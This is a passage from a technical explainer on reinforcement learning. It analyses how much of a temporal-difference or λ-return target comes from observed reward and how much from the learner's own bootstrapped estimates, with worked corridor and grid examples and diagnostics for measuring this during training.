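*VAPO* also adjusts the policy's λ to the length L of each answer:

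λ = 1 − 1/(αL)

where α is a constant. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, show that the final reward's weight at the first token is then roughly e^(−1/α), almost regardless of length. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, tested three values of α and give the corresponding first-step weights. Applying the averaging formula to the same rule gives α(1 − e^(−1/α)) for the whole of a long answer.

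| α | Reward's share at the first token | Reward's average share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 14% | 43% |
| 1.5 | 51% | 73% |

The rule stops reward's share from shrinking as answers get longer, but the size of that share still depends on α. Some projects instead set γ = λ = 1, which removes value estimates from the target. *SPPO* (2026) describes this as the standard setting for reasoning tasks with a sparse final reward.

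### A penalty on every step

Maze tasks often give a reward of −1 on every step until the agent reaches the goal, so rewards are not rare. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, a state 100 steps from the goal has a value of −63.4, and the observed penalties contribute −16.8 of the target, or 26%.

Those penalties don't help the learner tell one state from another, as we can see by comparing the five-step targets for states 100 and 50 steps from the goal, again with correct estimates.

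| Steps to the goal | Observed penalties | Estimate | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −4.9 | −58.5 | −63.4 |
| 50 | −4.9 | −34.6 | −39.5 |

The targets have the same observed part, so they differ only in their estimates. The observed part would be the same for any state more than five steps from the goal, including one in a dead end.

Splitting the value into a constant and a part that varies between states shows what the observations contribute. A reward of −1 per step forever would give a return of −100. Reaching the goal after m steps avoids all later penalties, which adds 100γᵐ, so the value is −100 + 100γᵐ. The −100 is the same for all states. The 100γᵐ is exactly what a single reward of 99 at the goal would produce, so the result for a single end reward applies to it. Observed reward therefore supplies λᵐ⁻¹ of the part that varies between states, or 0.6% at 100 steps.

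The 0.6% figure is better for judging what the agent learns from, because the only informative event is the end of the episode. The 26% mostly reflects a constant that the designer could have chosen differently. If a reward includes a constant while the episode lasts, it makes sense to subtract that constant before calculating the realised share.

### Several rewards and mixed signs

When there are several rewards, each supplies λᵏ of its own contribution to the target, where k is its delay after the first possible reward. Reward's overall share is

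Σ λᵏγᵏRₖ₊₁ / Σ γᵏRₖ₊₁

which is an average of λᵏ, with each reward weighted by how much it adds to the discounted return. Here γ no longer cancels, since it decides how much the distant rewards count relative to the near ones.

When rewards come at unpredictable times, b works well because it still gives the right fraction of the average target. Suppose a task never ends and every step has a 1% chance of a reward of 1, whatever the state. At γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, reward contributes 17% of the average target from every state.

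If the reward comes exactly every 100 steps and the state shows how many steps remain until the next one, rewards are just as rare as before, but their share with λ = 0.95 now ranges from 64% on the step that earns the reward to 0.4% on the step after it. So b is wrong for individual states when the state shows that the next reward is far off, and rarity alone doesn't make it wrong.

Rewards of opposite sign cause a different problem. In another example from Samiei and colleagues, a path has rewards of 0, 50 and −50. At γ = 0.9 its value is 45 − 40.5 = 4.5. In a λ-return with λ = 0.8, the rewards contribute 36 − 25.9 = 10.1 and the estimates contribute −5.6, so reward's share would be 10.1/4.5, or 224%. At γ = 1 the path's value is zero, so the share is undefined.

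One remedy is to add up the absolute values of the contributions. That gives 61.9 for the rewards and 7.4 for the estimates, so reward makes up 89% of the total. Reasoning tasks can need similar care. Yuan and colleagues score a correct answer 1 and a wrong one −1, so a question the model gets right half the time has an average value of zero. The final reward's weight, λᵐ⁻¹, is still well defined in that case and is safer to report.

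### A faster clock

Robots and industrial controllers have no natural step length, so the designer has to choose one. *Frequency-Uniform Log-Regret Reinforcement Learning for Diffusions* (2026) points out that halving the time between decisions doubles the number of steps in an episode without changing how long it lasts. A task with one final reward that took 100 steps would then take 200. With n = 20 or λ = 0.95, reward's average share of the training signal would drop from 20% to 10%. With λ = 0.95, its share at the first step would drop from 0.6% to 0.004%.

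To keep the same share, a designer who halves the time step has to double n or replace λ with its square root, for example changing 0.95 to about 0.975. The discount factor γ must also be replaced with its square root to keep the same reach in seconds. *ACERAC* (2021) applies this rule to time steps 3 and 10 times finer than usual. It raises γ to the power 1/3 or 1/10, does the same to λ in the algorithm that uses λ, and multiplies n by 3 or 10 in the algorithm that uses n.

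Adjusting only γ when the time step changes preserves the objective but alters the share of observed reward in the target. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine Mode* (2026) sets γ so that the horizon covers a fixed amount of simulated time. A horizon of 100 time units gives γ = 0.9 with decisions every 10 units, and would give 0.99 with decisions every unit. If λ or n stayed the same, the observed part of each target would then cover a tenth as much time. One-step Q-learning has no λ or n to adjust. *Making Deep Q-learning methods robust to time discretization* (2019) rescales the discount factor and rewards to suit the time step, but a one-step target still contains observed reward from only one time step.

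Keeping the share constant doesn't always help performance. Farrahi and Mahmood (2023), in *Reducing the Cost of Cycle-Time Tuning for Real-World Policy Optimization*, trained a simulated robot arm with PPO, starting from γ = 0.99, λ = 0.95 and a decision every 16 milliseconds. Rescaling both settings for shorter intervals made the results worse. They suggest that each estimate of the policy's update may have become noisier because it used more samples. They therefore recommend rescaling γ and λ only for intervals longer than the original. Under that rule, shortening the interval from 16 milliseconds to 4 reduces the average length of the returns in a λ-return from 0.32 seconds to 0.08, and the agent relies on its own estimates for all later rewards.

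With a one-step critic, shortening the interval between decisions can also make a biased learner worse. Gözel (2026), in *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability*, analysed a controller that observes one variable while a hidden one disturbs it. The critic incorrectly treats the hidden disturbance as a feature of the visible state. In the paper's main example, the best gain (strength of response) is 1.65, but the average update raises the gain until it settles at 24.8. When the interval is already short, halving it doubles the gain at which the controller settles. The result covers only the average update in one simple linear system, and Gözel doesn't claim that a learner with noisy updates converges to the same gain.

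### Spreading rewards across a grid

Samiei and colleagues varied the distance between rewards directly. Their agent moved around a grid and collected 40 rewards of 1 each, in two clusters of 20 at opposite ends. They drew the positions in each cluster from a Gaussian distribution and raised its standard deviation from 1 to 10 to scatter the rewards more widely. The agent learned a table of action values using Expected SARSA(λ), with λ fixed at 0.8. This TD method bootstraps from the average value of the next state's actions under the current policy. The experiment compared ten discount factors, from 0.5 to 1, over ten random seeds.

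After about 9,900 episodes, the learner collected the most reward with a discount factor of 0.938 for standard deviations from 1 to 5 and 0.969 for those from 6 to 10. The corresponding horizons, 1/(1 − γ), are about 16 and 32 steps. The best discount factor also rose when the number of rewards per cluster was cut from 20 to 2, and it rose more when the rewards were widely scattered. These tests used five seeds.

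The evidence is better for the direction of the effect than for its size. Each discount factor tested had roughly twice the horizon of the one before, and the best discount factor moved by only one step, so the horizon of the true optimum could have changed by more or less than a factor of two. As described, the agent's state included its position and orientation but not which rewards it had already collected, so each value estimate mixes visits made before and after a reward was gone.

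Samiei and colleagues didn't measure what the targets were made of, but the formulas allow a rough estimate. At λ = 0.8, raising the discount factor from 0.938 to 0.969 raises b from 0.75 to 0.86. For the realised share, consider a state with one reward 5 steps away and another 30 steps away. Observed reward supplies 34% of the target at the lower discount factor and 28% at the higher one, nearly all of it from the nearer reward. If the nearer reward were 10 steps away, reward's share would drop to about 10% and 9%, a much larger change than the one caused by raising the discount factor.

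## Tracing bootstrapped values back to the rewards they came from

The realised share counts every value estimate as the learner's own contribution, but the learner usually built that estimate from rewards in earlier episodes. A target can therefore consist almost entirely of estimates and still derive wholly from reward. The reward origin of an estimate is the part traceable through earlier updates to observed reward. The rest comes from the initial guess or from errors that the learning method introduces.

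### A corridor of ten states

Suppose an agent walks along a corridor from state 1 to state 10 and receives a reward of 1 on leaving state 10, which ends the episode. All other rewards are zero, γ is 1 and every estimate starts at 0. The learning rate is also 1, so each update replaces an estimate with its target. The true value of every state is 1.

In the first episode, a one-step learner changes only its estimate for state 10, because every other target is zero. In the second episode, the target for state 9 is a reward of 0 plus the stored value of 1 for state 10, so the estimate for state 9 also rises to 1. The reward's effect moves back one state per episode and reaches state 1 in the tenth.

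With three-step returns, the first episode raises the estimates for states 8, 9 and 10, whose targets all include the reward. The second episode passes those values back to states 5 to 7, the third to states 2 to 4, and the fourth to state 1. A Monte Carlo learner raises all of these estimates in one episode.

| Target | Episodes until every estimate is 1 | Updates that change an estimate | Of these, updates with the reward in the target |
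|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Three steps | 4 | 10 | 3 |
| Monte Carlo | 1 | 10 | 10 |

The three learners end with identical tables, and every value in them comes entirely from the reward of 1 at the end of the corridor. In the next episode, however, reward will directly supply an average of 10%, 30% and 100% of their respective targets.

The order of the updates also affects how soon the one-step learner finishes. If it stored its first episode and then updated the states from last to first, it would finish after one episode instead of ten, even though nine of its ten targets would still contain no reward.

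### How the initial guess fades

For a table of values and a fixed policy, splitting each state's value V into two entries makes the tracing exact. The reward entry starts at zero, and the guess entry starts at the state's initial value. At each one-step update, the reward entry moves towards R plus γ times the next state's reward entry, and the guess entry moves towards γ times the next state's guess entry. The two entries always add up to V because the update only adds numbers and multiplies them by constants. This method follows directly from the update rule, but it isn't a standard published measure.

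In a full sweep, the learner moves every estimate all the way to its average target. Each new guess entry is then a weighted sum of old guess entries, with weights that add up to at most b, the contraction factor. After k sweeps, the initial guess has a remaining influence of at most

bᵏ

For one-step TD at γ = 0.99, this falls to 1% after about 459 sweeps. At λ = 0.95, where b is 0.83, it takes about 25 sweeps. With a learning rate of 0.1 instead of 1, these rise to about 4,600 and 270.

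After k sweeps of one-step updates, each value estimate equals the average k-step return, which is the sum of k discounted rewards and γᵏ times an initial value estimate. The learner builds this return from one-step targets that each contain only one reward.

When γ is 1, b is also 1 for one-step targets, so the bound is uninformative. The initial guess in the corridor still disappears completely after ten sweeps, because the terminal state's value is known to be zero and every chain of estimates ends there.

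### Estimates with no reward behind them

Designers sometimes set initial values high to encourage exploration. If every estimate in the corridor starts at 5 instead of 0, the one-step learner lowers the value of state 10 to 1 in the first episode, state 9 in the second, and so on. After five episodes, states 1 to 5 still have a value of 5, though no reward supports it. In the sixth episode, the targets for states 1 to 4 are also 5, so their TD errors are zero. Agreement between neighbouring estimates is therefore not evidence that either derives from reward.

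With a smaller learning rate, each estimate mixes the initial guess with observed reward. At a learning rate of 0.1, the guess still makes up 98% of the weight in state 1's estimate after 50 episodes, 45% after 100 and 0.4% after 200. If the initial guess is 5, the estimate after 100 episodes is 0.45 × 5 + 0.55 × 1 = 2.8. By then the guess has almost no weight in state 10's estimate, so a single figure for the whole table would hide the difference between states.

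Daley and colleagues describe an extreme case in which every reward is zero and the initial values are random numbers. Monte Carlo returns are then always zero, while TD targets vary from step to step entirely because of the random initial values.

A value estimate can also come entirely from reward and still be out of date. *Competitive exploration in structured environments* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) models a forager on a line of sites with a small reward at one end and a larger, undiscovered one at the other. The learning rate is 1, and values spread one site at a time as the forager moves. With rewards of 1 and 5, eight steps apart, and γ = 0.95, the middle site first gets a value of 16.3 from the small reward alone. After the forager finds the large reward, the middle site stays at 16.3 until the forager walks back through it and raises its value to 81.5. Both values come entirely from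 reward, but until that update the estimate doesn't reflect the large reward the forager has already found.

### Values that spread between similar states

The effect of the initial guess fades with further updates, but an error added at every update persists because each update replaces what discounting removed. If every target is too high by e, the estimates can end up too high by e/(1 − b), where b is the discount on the bootstrapped value. *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning* (2026) gives this scaling for a critic that evaluates several actions at a time. At γ = 0.99, the error is multiplied by 100 for one-step targets and by about 20 for five-step targets.

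Neural networks are one source of such errors, because an update to one state's estimate also shifts the estimates for states the agent didn't visit. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (Tang and Berseth, 2024) calls these shifts churn and describes the shift at another state as roughly proportional to the TD error at the updated state multiplied by the similarity of the two states' gradients. It also cites a finding by Schaul and colleagues (2022) that a single ordinary update changed the highest-valued action in about 10% of an agent's stored states.

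A neural network can carry value between states that look similar to it, whether or not the agent can move between them. Penedones, Vincent and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Temporal Difference Learning with Neural Networks*, using two rooms separated by a wall. Only the lower room contained a reward, and the agent could not cross the wall, so every state in the upper room had a true value of zero. Monte Carlo training produced errors close to the wall. TD training spread them much further into the upper room, because it used the value estimates of states near the wall as targets for their neighbours. The false value in the upper room came from a reward that the agent could never collect from there.

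They also worked out a simpler case by hand. An agent walks at random along a line of states numbered from 0, and all rewards are zero. The function approximator can represent every state correctly except state 0, where it is stuck at some positive number. A Monte Carlo learner would be wrong only at state 0. A TD learner settles on estimates that shrink by a constant factor r per state, where

r = [1 − √(1 − 4pqγ²)]/(2pγ)

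with p the chance of stepping away from state 0 and q the chance of stepping towards it. For p = 0.4 and γ = 0.99, r is 0.956, and state 10 still has 64% of the false value at state 0. At γ = 0.9 it has 5%. No number of further updates removes this value, because state 0 keeps supplying it.

Approximation error can also make targets inconsistent with one another. *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning* (Bengio, Pineau and Precup, 2020) gives an example with no rewards, so the training signal comes entirely from the network's own estimates. With γ equal to 1 and estimates of 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2 for six successive states, the TD errors alternate between +1 and −1. If the network generalises so strongly that raising one estimate raises them all, every update moves half of the estimates the wrong way. Estimates of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 have TD errors of the same size but don't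 conflict in this way.

Bengio and colleagues also trained networks to evaluate an expert's play in the game Ms. Pac-Man. As λ approached 1, the gradients at neighbouring states became more alike, which suggests that observed rewards were more coherent targets. They don't claim to fully explain why bootstrapped networks generalise worse.

There is also no exact way to divide such a network's estimate between past rewards and initial parameters, because its output isn't a simple sum of its parameters.

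### Picking the highest of several noisy estimates

Q-learning bootstraps from the highest estimated action value in the next state, and if the estimates are noisy, the highest is more likely to be one with a positive error. When all the actions are equally good and the errors are independent and normally distributed, Rawat gives the average overestimate as the standard deviation of the errors times the expected maximum of as many standard normal draws as there are actions. For ten actions that are all worth zero and errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest estimate averages 0.154. The overestimate nearly vanishes when one action is better than the rest by much more than the noise.

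This can happen even if every action value is an average of observed rewards. Tracing the values back would then attribute the whole 0.154 to reward, which is correct in the sense that each value came from rewards the agent received. But the expected reward is zero, and the 0.154 enters the target because taking the maximum selects values that are high by chance.

The next update can pass that chance overestimate back to earlier states. Lee (2026), in *Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning*, separates positive from negative errors and derives a faster guaranteed rate of decline for the negative ones. Lee presents this as indirect evidence, because it compares two upper bounds, and negative errors may not shrink faster in every run. Methods with two sets of estimates, such as Double Q-learning, reduce the overestimation by choosing the action with one set and evaluating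 it with the other.

### Seldom-visited states

A real learner updates only the states it visits, so a state it never visits keeps its initial guess in full. *A Lyapunov Theory for Finite-Sample Guarantees of Asynchronous Q-Learning and TD-Learning Variants* (2021) gives TD(λ) a contraction factor like the earlier one for Q-learning. For long λ-returns, this factor is 1 − D(1 − b), where D is again the least-visited state's share of updates. With 100 equally visited states, γ = 0.99 and a learning rate of 1, the bound on the initial guess's influence falls to 1% after about 46,000 average updates with one-step targets, or about 2,700 with λ = 0.95. If one state gets only one update in 10,000, both figures become 100 times larger.

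These are worst-case guarantees, and for prediction they overstate the problem. An estimate for a rare state seldom appears in a target because the agent seldom reaches that state. Q-learning lacks this protection because its maximum covers actions the agent has never tried. If an untried action's estimate starts at 5 and the best tried action is worth 1, the target uses the 5. An agent that is still acting will probably try the action and correct the estimate. An agent that learns only from a stored dataset can't, so its targets keep using the initial guess or whatever the network outputs for that action.

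### A policy that changes faster than its values

So far the policy has been fixed. When it changes, the true values change too, but the existing estimates still describe the old policy. They then act as an initial guess, and their influence declines by the same factor bᵏ. If the policy changes after every ten sweeps, estimates from before the last change can keep up to 90% of their influence with one-step targets at γ = 0.99, or 16% at λ = 0.95. These estimates bring real reward into the target, but it was earned under a policy the agent no longer follows.

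Tang and Berseth describe a cycle that can occur in deep networks. Updating the value network also shifts its estimates elsewhere, which changes the policy, and the changed policy then biases the next round of value updates. They reduced this cycle by penalising changes in the networks' outputs on a separate batch of data, which improved learning in many of their tests.

A related mixture arises when an agent explores while learning the values of its greedy policy, the one that always takes the highest-valued action. Peng's Q(λ), a common method, includes the rewards that follow exploratory actions in its λ-returns. Watkins' Q(λ) cuts the return at each exploratory action. *Gated Q-learning* (Daley, 2026) proposes Gated Q(λ), a method between the two that reduces λ by a factor χ at each exploratory action. Daley proves that these methods converge to the value of a policy that mixes greedy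 and exploratory actions.

Daley tested these methods on a 19-state random walk in which the agent moved left or right with equal chance. The best settings imply a final mixture that takes the non-greedy action 35% of the time for Peng's method, 23% for Gated Q(λ) and zero for Watkins' method. Gated Q(λ) learned fastest over the 500 steps of training, averaged over 300 runs. Rewards from the wrong policy helped at that stage because they carried information back sooner. Daley notes that longer training would favour Watkins' method, which has no lasting bias.

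### Delayed copies of the network

DQN computes its targets with an older copy of the network, the target network, which it replaces at fixed intervals, so each target uses the learner's own past estimate. The delay makes targets steadier but slows the spread of reward. If the corridor's one-step learner used a copy of its table that it refreshed after every fifth episode, the value of state 10 would reach 1 in the first episode, that of state 9 in the sixth and that of state 1 in the 46th. The learner would still make ten changes, with reward in only one of the targets.

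In *The Role of Target Update Frequencies in Q-Learning*, Weissmann, Aach and colleagues (2026) analyse this delay for tables of values. They treat the updates between two refreshes as one approximate sweep. Each refresh shrinks the largest error by a factor of γ and adds a new error that depends on how closely the learner has approached its frozen targets. The initial guess therefore fades with the number of refreshes rather than updates. With a refresh every 1,000 updates and γ = 0.99, it takes about 459,000 updates to guarantee that the initial guess's influence has fallen to 1%, even if the learner matches its frozen targets perfectly each time.

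In tests on a small grid, Weissmann and colleagues found that refreshing the targets at short intervals gave quick early progress and then a plateau, because the learner adopted its estimates as new targets before averaging out their noise. With long intervals, it learned more slowly but eventually got further. Their analysis supports lengthening the interval by a constant factor at each refresh. The proven improvement over the best fixed interval is only logarithmic in the desired accuracy, though the gain on the grid was larger.

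Many agents instead move the copy a small fraction τ of the way towards the current network at every update. With τ = 0.01, the copy's parameters are on average about 100 updates old. *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the choice as a trade-off between stability and recency, and prioritizes updates on which the current network and its copy agree.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that target networks, which are delayed copies of the value network, stabilise bootstrapped updates without changing where they converge. The copies can't remove an error that the value network reintroduces at every refresh, and Bengio and colleagues suggest that freezing the targets can worsen inconsistencies between neighbouring states.

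## Measuring the share while a learner trains

The formulas above assume simple reward patterns or correct value estimates. During training, a programmer can instead inspect the targets the learner actually uses. The five procedures below range from a log that adds almost no overhead to an experiment that needs extra training runs. Published studies have used methods similar to some of them.

The one-step targets from the last four steps of an episode, with γ = 1 and a reward of 1 at the end, show how much the results can differ.

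| Step | Current estimate | Reward part | Estimate part | Target | TD error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

### Logging the two parts of each target

The cheapest procedure logs the reward part P and the estimate part E of each target G and compares their absolute sizes:

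size share of estimates = Σ|E| / (Σ|P| + Σ|E|)

For λ-returns, one backward pass through the data gives both parts:

Pₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γλPₜ₊₁

Eₜ = γ(1 − λ)V(Sₜ₊₁) + γλEₜ₊₁

P and E both start from zero when the rollout stops at the end of an episode. If it stops before the episode ends, P still starts from zero, but E starts from the value estimate of the last state.

In the table, the reward parts add up to 1 and the estimate parts to 2.2, so estimates supply 2.2/3.2 of the total, or 69%. Averaging the four targets' shares gives 75%, because three of the targets contain no reward.

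The size share shows where the numbers in the targets came from, but a large target doesn't always cause a large update. The fourth target is entirely reward, yet its TD error is only 0.1 because the learner already expected 0.9.

Inflated estimates also raise the size share. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*, describe a loop that can start when a Q-learning network trains on a move with a positive reward. The update raises the chosen action's value in the current state, and also in the next state if the network represents the two states similarly. The action is then more likely to have the highest value in the next state, so the following target uses the inflated value and the cycle repeats. If the learner keeps replaying one such move with reward r, the action's estimated value approaches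 r/(1 − γ).

With r = 1 and γ = 0.99, that limit is 100, and 99 of it comes from the estimate. If no other reward follows the move, its true value is 1, so the 99 is all error. The size share is 99%, the same as for a correct one-step learner on a task that gives a reward of 1 at every step.

Chen and colleagues logged a warning sign for this loop in the Atari game *Alien*. In each training batch of 32 moves, they counted how often the action taken was also the highest-valued action in the next state. The count was consistently high, whereas chance would produce fewer than two matches per batch if all 18 actions were equally likely. The count is easy to log alongside the size share, but a high count doesn't prove inflation, since a good player often repeats an action for several steps. The limit r/(1 − γ) also comes from an idealised case in which the learner replays a single move.

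### Splitting the variance of the targets

The same log also shows which part makes targets differ from one another. The variance of the targets splits exactly into two covariances:

Var(G) = Cov(P, G) + Cov(E, G)

Dividing each covariance by Var(G) gives two shares that add up to 100%.

The four targets average 0.8 and have a variance of 0.025. The reward part has a covariance of 0.05 with the target, and the estimate part has a covariance of −0.025. Dividing each covariance by the variance attributes 200% of the variance to reward and −100% to estimates, even though estimates supply 69% of the targets by size.

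The negative share arises because the estimate part drops to zero at the step where the reward arrives. Between the third and fourth steps, the estimate part falls from 0.9 to 0 and the reward part rises from 0 to 1, so the target rises only from 0.9 to 1. The reward part has a variance of 0.1875 and the estimate part 0.1125, but their covariance of −0.1375 cancels most of the total. Dividing by the small variance that remains produces the extreme percentages.

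On the first three steps, the reward part never changes, so the estimates account for all the variance. Adding the fourth step moves their share from 100% to −100%, but this doesn't mean that the estimates made the targets worse. Batches with and without a reward can give opposite results, so a reliable split has to be calculated over many batches together.

The split also becomes less stable as this learner improves. The true value of all four states is 1, so the targets get closer together and their variance approaches zero. Reporting the two variances and the covariance, calculated separately for targets with and without reward, is safer than reporting the percentages alone.

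### Shifting the estimates

A third procedure adds a small amount ε to every value estimate used in the targets and recomputes them from the same data:

sensitivity = average of (new target − old target) / ε

The first three targets in the table move by ε and the fourth doesn't move, so the average sensitivity is 0.75. This is the bootstrapped weight b averaged over real data, including episode endings and rollout cut-offs. The shift test is useful when an algorithm varies λ from step to step, which makes b hard to calculate by hand. It can also reveal whether a program wrongly treats a time limit as a true ending. If an episode reaches a time limit but would have continued, the last one-step target should move by γε, but with this error it doesn't move.

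In Q-learning, the shift must be the same for every action, or it may change which action has the highest value.

The sensitivity measured by the shift test does not depend on the rewards. It would still be 0.75 if the final reward were 0 or 1,000. Multiplying the estimates by 1 + ε, instead of adding ε to them, raises the sum of the four targets by 2.2ε. Dividing by the original sum of 3.2 gives 0.69ε, and the coefficient 0.69 is the size share.

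A uniform shift is artificial, because real estimates change by different amounts in different states. Che and colleagues measured the changes that occur in training. For each of 16 Atari games, they stored 256 sequences of random play and 256 played by a frozen policy, each 32 steps long. They recomputed the targets for these sequences at 51 checkpoints. The observations, actions and rewards stayed fixed, so the targets changed only because the learner's estimates did.

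They compared their Short-to-Long agent with a version that uses a discount factor of 0.99 for all four networks. The main measure was the drift between successive checkpoints:

drift = root-mean-square change in the targets / standard deviation of the targets at the first checkpoint

The result was an average over time and over the three networks that don't choose actions. Four random seeds per game gave 64 paired runs, and the targets drifted less with the smaller discount factors in every pair. The average difference was 9.7 initial standard deviations (95% interval 3.4 to 17.6), or 0.17 without dividing by the standard deviation (interval 0.10 to 0.25).

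A lower discount factor weakens the effect of distant estimates on the target. Che and colleagues calculate that a change in an estimate 32 steps ahead has 21 times less effect at γ = 0.9 than at 0.99. But a lower discount factor also makes the values smaller, so the same percentage change in the estimates moves the targets less. For example, a reward of 1 at every step gives a value of 4 at γ = 0.75 and 100 at γ = 0.99. Dividing by the spread of the targets at the first checkpoint probably doesn't remove this difference, because the networks have had very little training by then. The experiment is strong evidence that shorter horizons make targets steadier, but it doesn't isolate the effect of b. The network that chooses actions had γ = 0.99 in both versions, and the main measure excluded it.

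### Comparing updates with Monte Carlo returns

A stored episode also allows a comparison between the update the learner made and the one it would have made from observed rewards alone. For a neural network, the two updates are sums over the visited states:

bootstrapped update = Σ (G − V) × gradient of V

Monte Carlo update = Σ (Monte Carlo return − V) × gradient of V

Comparing the updates requires both their cosine similarity and the ratio of their lengths. The cosine similarity measures whether they point in the same direction, from 1 for identical directions to −1 for opposite ones. The ratio compares their sizes.

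When the values are stored in a table, the errors form the update. In the example, every Monte Carlo return is 1, which gives errors of 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. The TD errors are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1. The cosine similarity between the two updates is 0.85, and the bootstrapped update is 37% as long as the Monte Carlo update. Bootstrapping moves the estimates in roughly the right direction but passes on only part of the Monte Carlo error, from a fifth in the first state to all of it in the last.

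If the value estimates are correct, n-step and Monte Carlo updates agree on average even when estimates make up 99% of every n-step target. This is because an n-step target differs from the Monte Carlo return only by γⁿ times the gap between the estimate and the return that followed. The comparison therefore shows how much bootstrapping changes learning, which depends on the accuracy of the estimates as well as their share of the target.

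Noise can also make the bootstrapped and Monte Carlo updates disagree when nothing is wrong. Suppose a state's estimate is correctly 0.5 because half of all episodes return 1 and the other half return 0. Every Monte Carlo error is then 0.5 or −0.5, though there is nothing left to learn. The effect of noise can be estimated by computing Monte Carlo updates from two separate sets of episodes and measuring their cosine similarity, c. Even the exact average Monte Carlo update would have a similarity of only about √c with either one. If c is 0.25, a bootstrapped update with a similarity of 0.5 therefore agrees with the Monte Carlo update about as closely as the exact average would.

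The stored episodes must come from the current policy. On a task without episodes, a very long n-step return can replace the Monte Carlo return.

Bengio and colleagues made a related comparison using recorded expert play from three Atari games. They trained networks on several kinds of target, including the Monte Carlo return, the value estimate of a fixed, fully trained network, and a one-step target that bootstrapped from that same fixed network. They measured how much each update reduced the TD loss (the squared TD error) at states up to 30 steps before or after the updated one. The two targets that used the fixed network had almost identical effects, and an update usually reduced the loss at states up to about ten steps away.

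Ordinary Q-learning, which bootstraps from the network it is training, reduced the loss at neighbouring states by less than a tenth as much as one-step targets from the fixed network did. Both kinds of target give the next state's estimate the same weight, γ, so the shift test would have given the same result for both. The difference must therefore come from the estimates themselves, which were less accurate in ordinary Q-learning and kept changing.

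Bengio and colleagues also tracked how often the TD error changed sign within five-step windows. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, agents did much worse when their networks generalised strongly between states and their TD errors often changed sign. Tracking sign changes takes far less computation than a full comparison of gradients.

### Withholding reward

The most expensive procedure removes reward for a period and measures how much learning continues. It needs a second run from the same starting point that keeps its reward:

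continuing share = fall in value error without reward / fall in value error with reward

The result depends on how the experimenter removes the reward. After one episode in the corridor of ten states, whose only reward comes at the end, the one-step learner correctly values state 10 at 1 but values the other nine states at 0, for a total error of 9. If the experimenter keeps the reward, nine more episodes bring the error to zero.

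Suppose the experimenter skips every update whose target includes the reward. The estimate for state 10 stays at 1, and the other estimates rise to 1 one by one over the next nine episodes. The total error again falls to zero, so the continuing share is 100%.

Suppose instead that the experimenter replaces the reward with zero. In the second episode, the estimate for state 9 rises to 1 and the estimate for state 10 falls to 0. In the third, the estimate for state 8 rises to 1 and the estimate for state 9 falls to 0. A single value of 1 moves back through the corridor, reaches state 1 in the tenth episode and disappears in the eleventh. After nine episodes without reward, the total error is still 9, so the continuing share is 0%.

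In the second version, with rewards set to zero, the learner learns that leaving the corridor earns no reward, which is new information about a changed task. Skipping updates is better for finding out what the learner can still learn from its existing estimates. Counting changes to the table would be misleading, because zeroed rewards cause many changes without reducing the error.

The result also depends on when the experimenter starts withholding reward. If reward is withheld from the first episode, every estimate stays at zero. The procedure therefore measures how much value the learner has already stored but not yet passed back to earlier states. A Monte Carlo learner stops learning when the experimenter skips updates that contain the reward, because all its targets contain the reward. In control tasks, the policy also has to stay fixed, or the agent will start visiting different states.

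In *On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analyse theoretically how learning proceeds at stages that have no reward of their own. Their tasks have a fixed number of stages, H, and each stage has its own small neural network. All the networks start with an output of zero and take one gradient step at a time towards targets from the previous copy of the next stage's network. Stage h gets its first informative target at update H − h + 1, so in a task with ten stages, the first stage gets no informative target until the tenth update.

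They prove that the next stage's estimate can supply a useful target before it is accurate. For a special family of tasks, the number of updates needed is roughly proportional to the number of stages times the number of observed variables. The guarantee allows for sampling error, the limited size of the networks, and any shift that is the same for all actions and so doesn't affect the choice between them.

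The proof supports the idea behind the corridor example, that an incomplete estimate can train earlier ones. However, the tasks were built for the analysis and reward continues throughout training, so the result doesn't show how long an ordinary deep network would keep improving after its reward stopped.

### When a harmless change of reward alters the share

Some changes to the reward leave the best policy unchanged but alter how much of the target comes from estimates. The simplest is adding a constant c to every reward on a task that never ends, which raises every discounted value by c/(1 − γ) (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024, *Reward Centering*).

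One of their examples is a loop of three states that pays 3 on one move and 0 on the other two, an average of 1 per step. At γ = 0.99, the correct values are about 101, 99 and 100, and estimates make up 99% of the one-step targets by size. Subtracting the average from each reward gives rewards of 2, −1 and −1 and values close to 1, −1 and 0, which lowers the estimates' share by size to 33%. The covariance split is about 150% for reward and −50% for estimates in both versions, because subtracting a constant doesn't change variances or covariances.

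On episodic tasks, adding a constant to every reward rewards or penalises longer episodes. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) make this point in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*. They also found that, on tasks that never end, the deep reinforcement learning algorithms they tested did poorly when all rewards shared a large offset. Subtracting a learned average reward removed this sensitivity.

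Naik and colleagues show why a constant offset in the values slows learning. On a task with an average reward of 0.25, a TD learner whose estimates started at zero had an initial error of roughly 0.25/(1 − γ), or 25 at γ = 0.99. It eventually matched the accuracy of a learner that subtracted the exact average reward from the start, but it first had to learn the offset for every estimate.

Potential-based shaping is a more general change. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, add an extra reward to each move from S to S′:

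F = γΦ(S′) − Φ(S)

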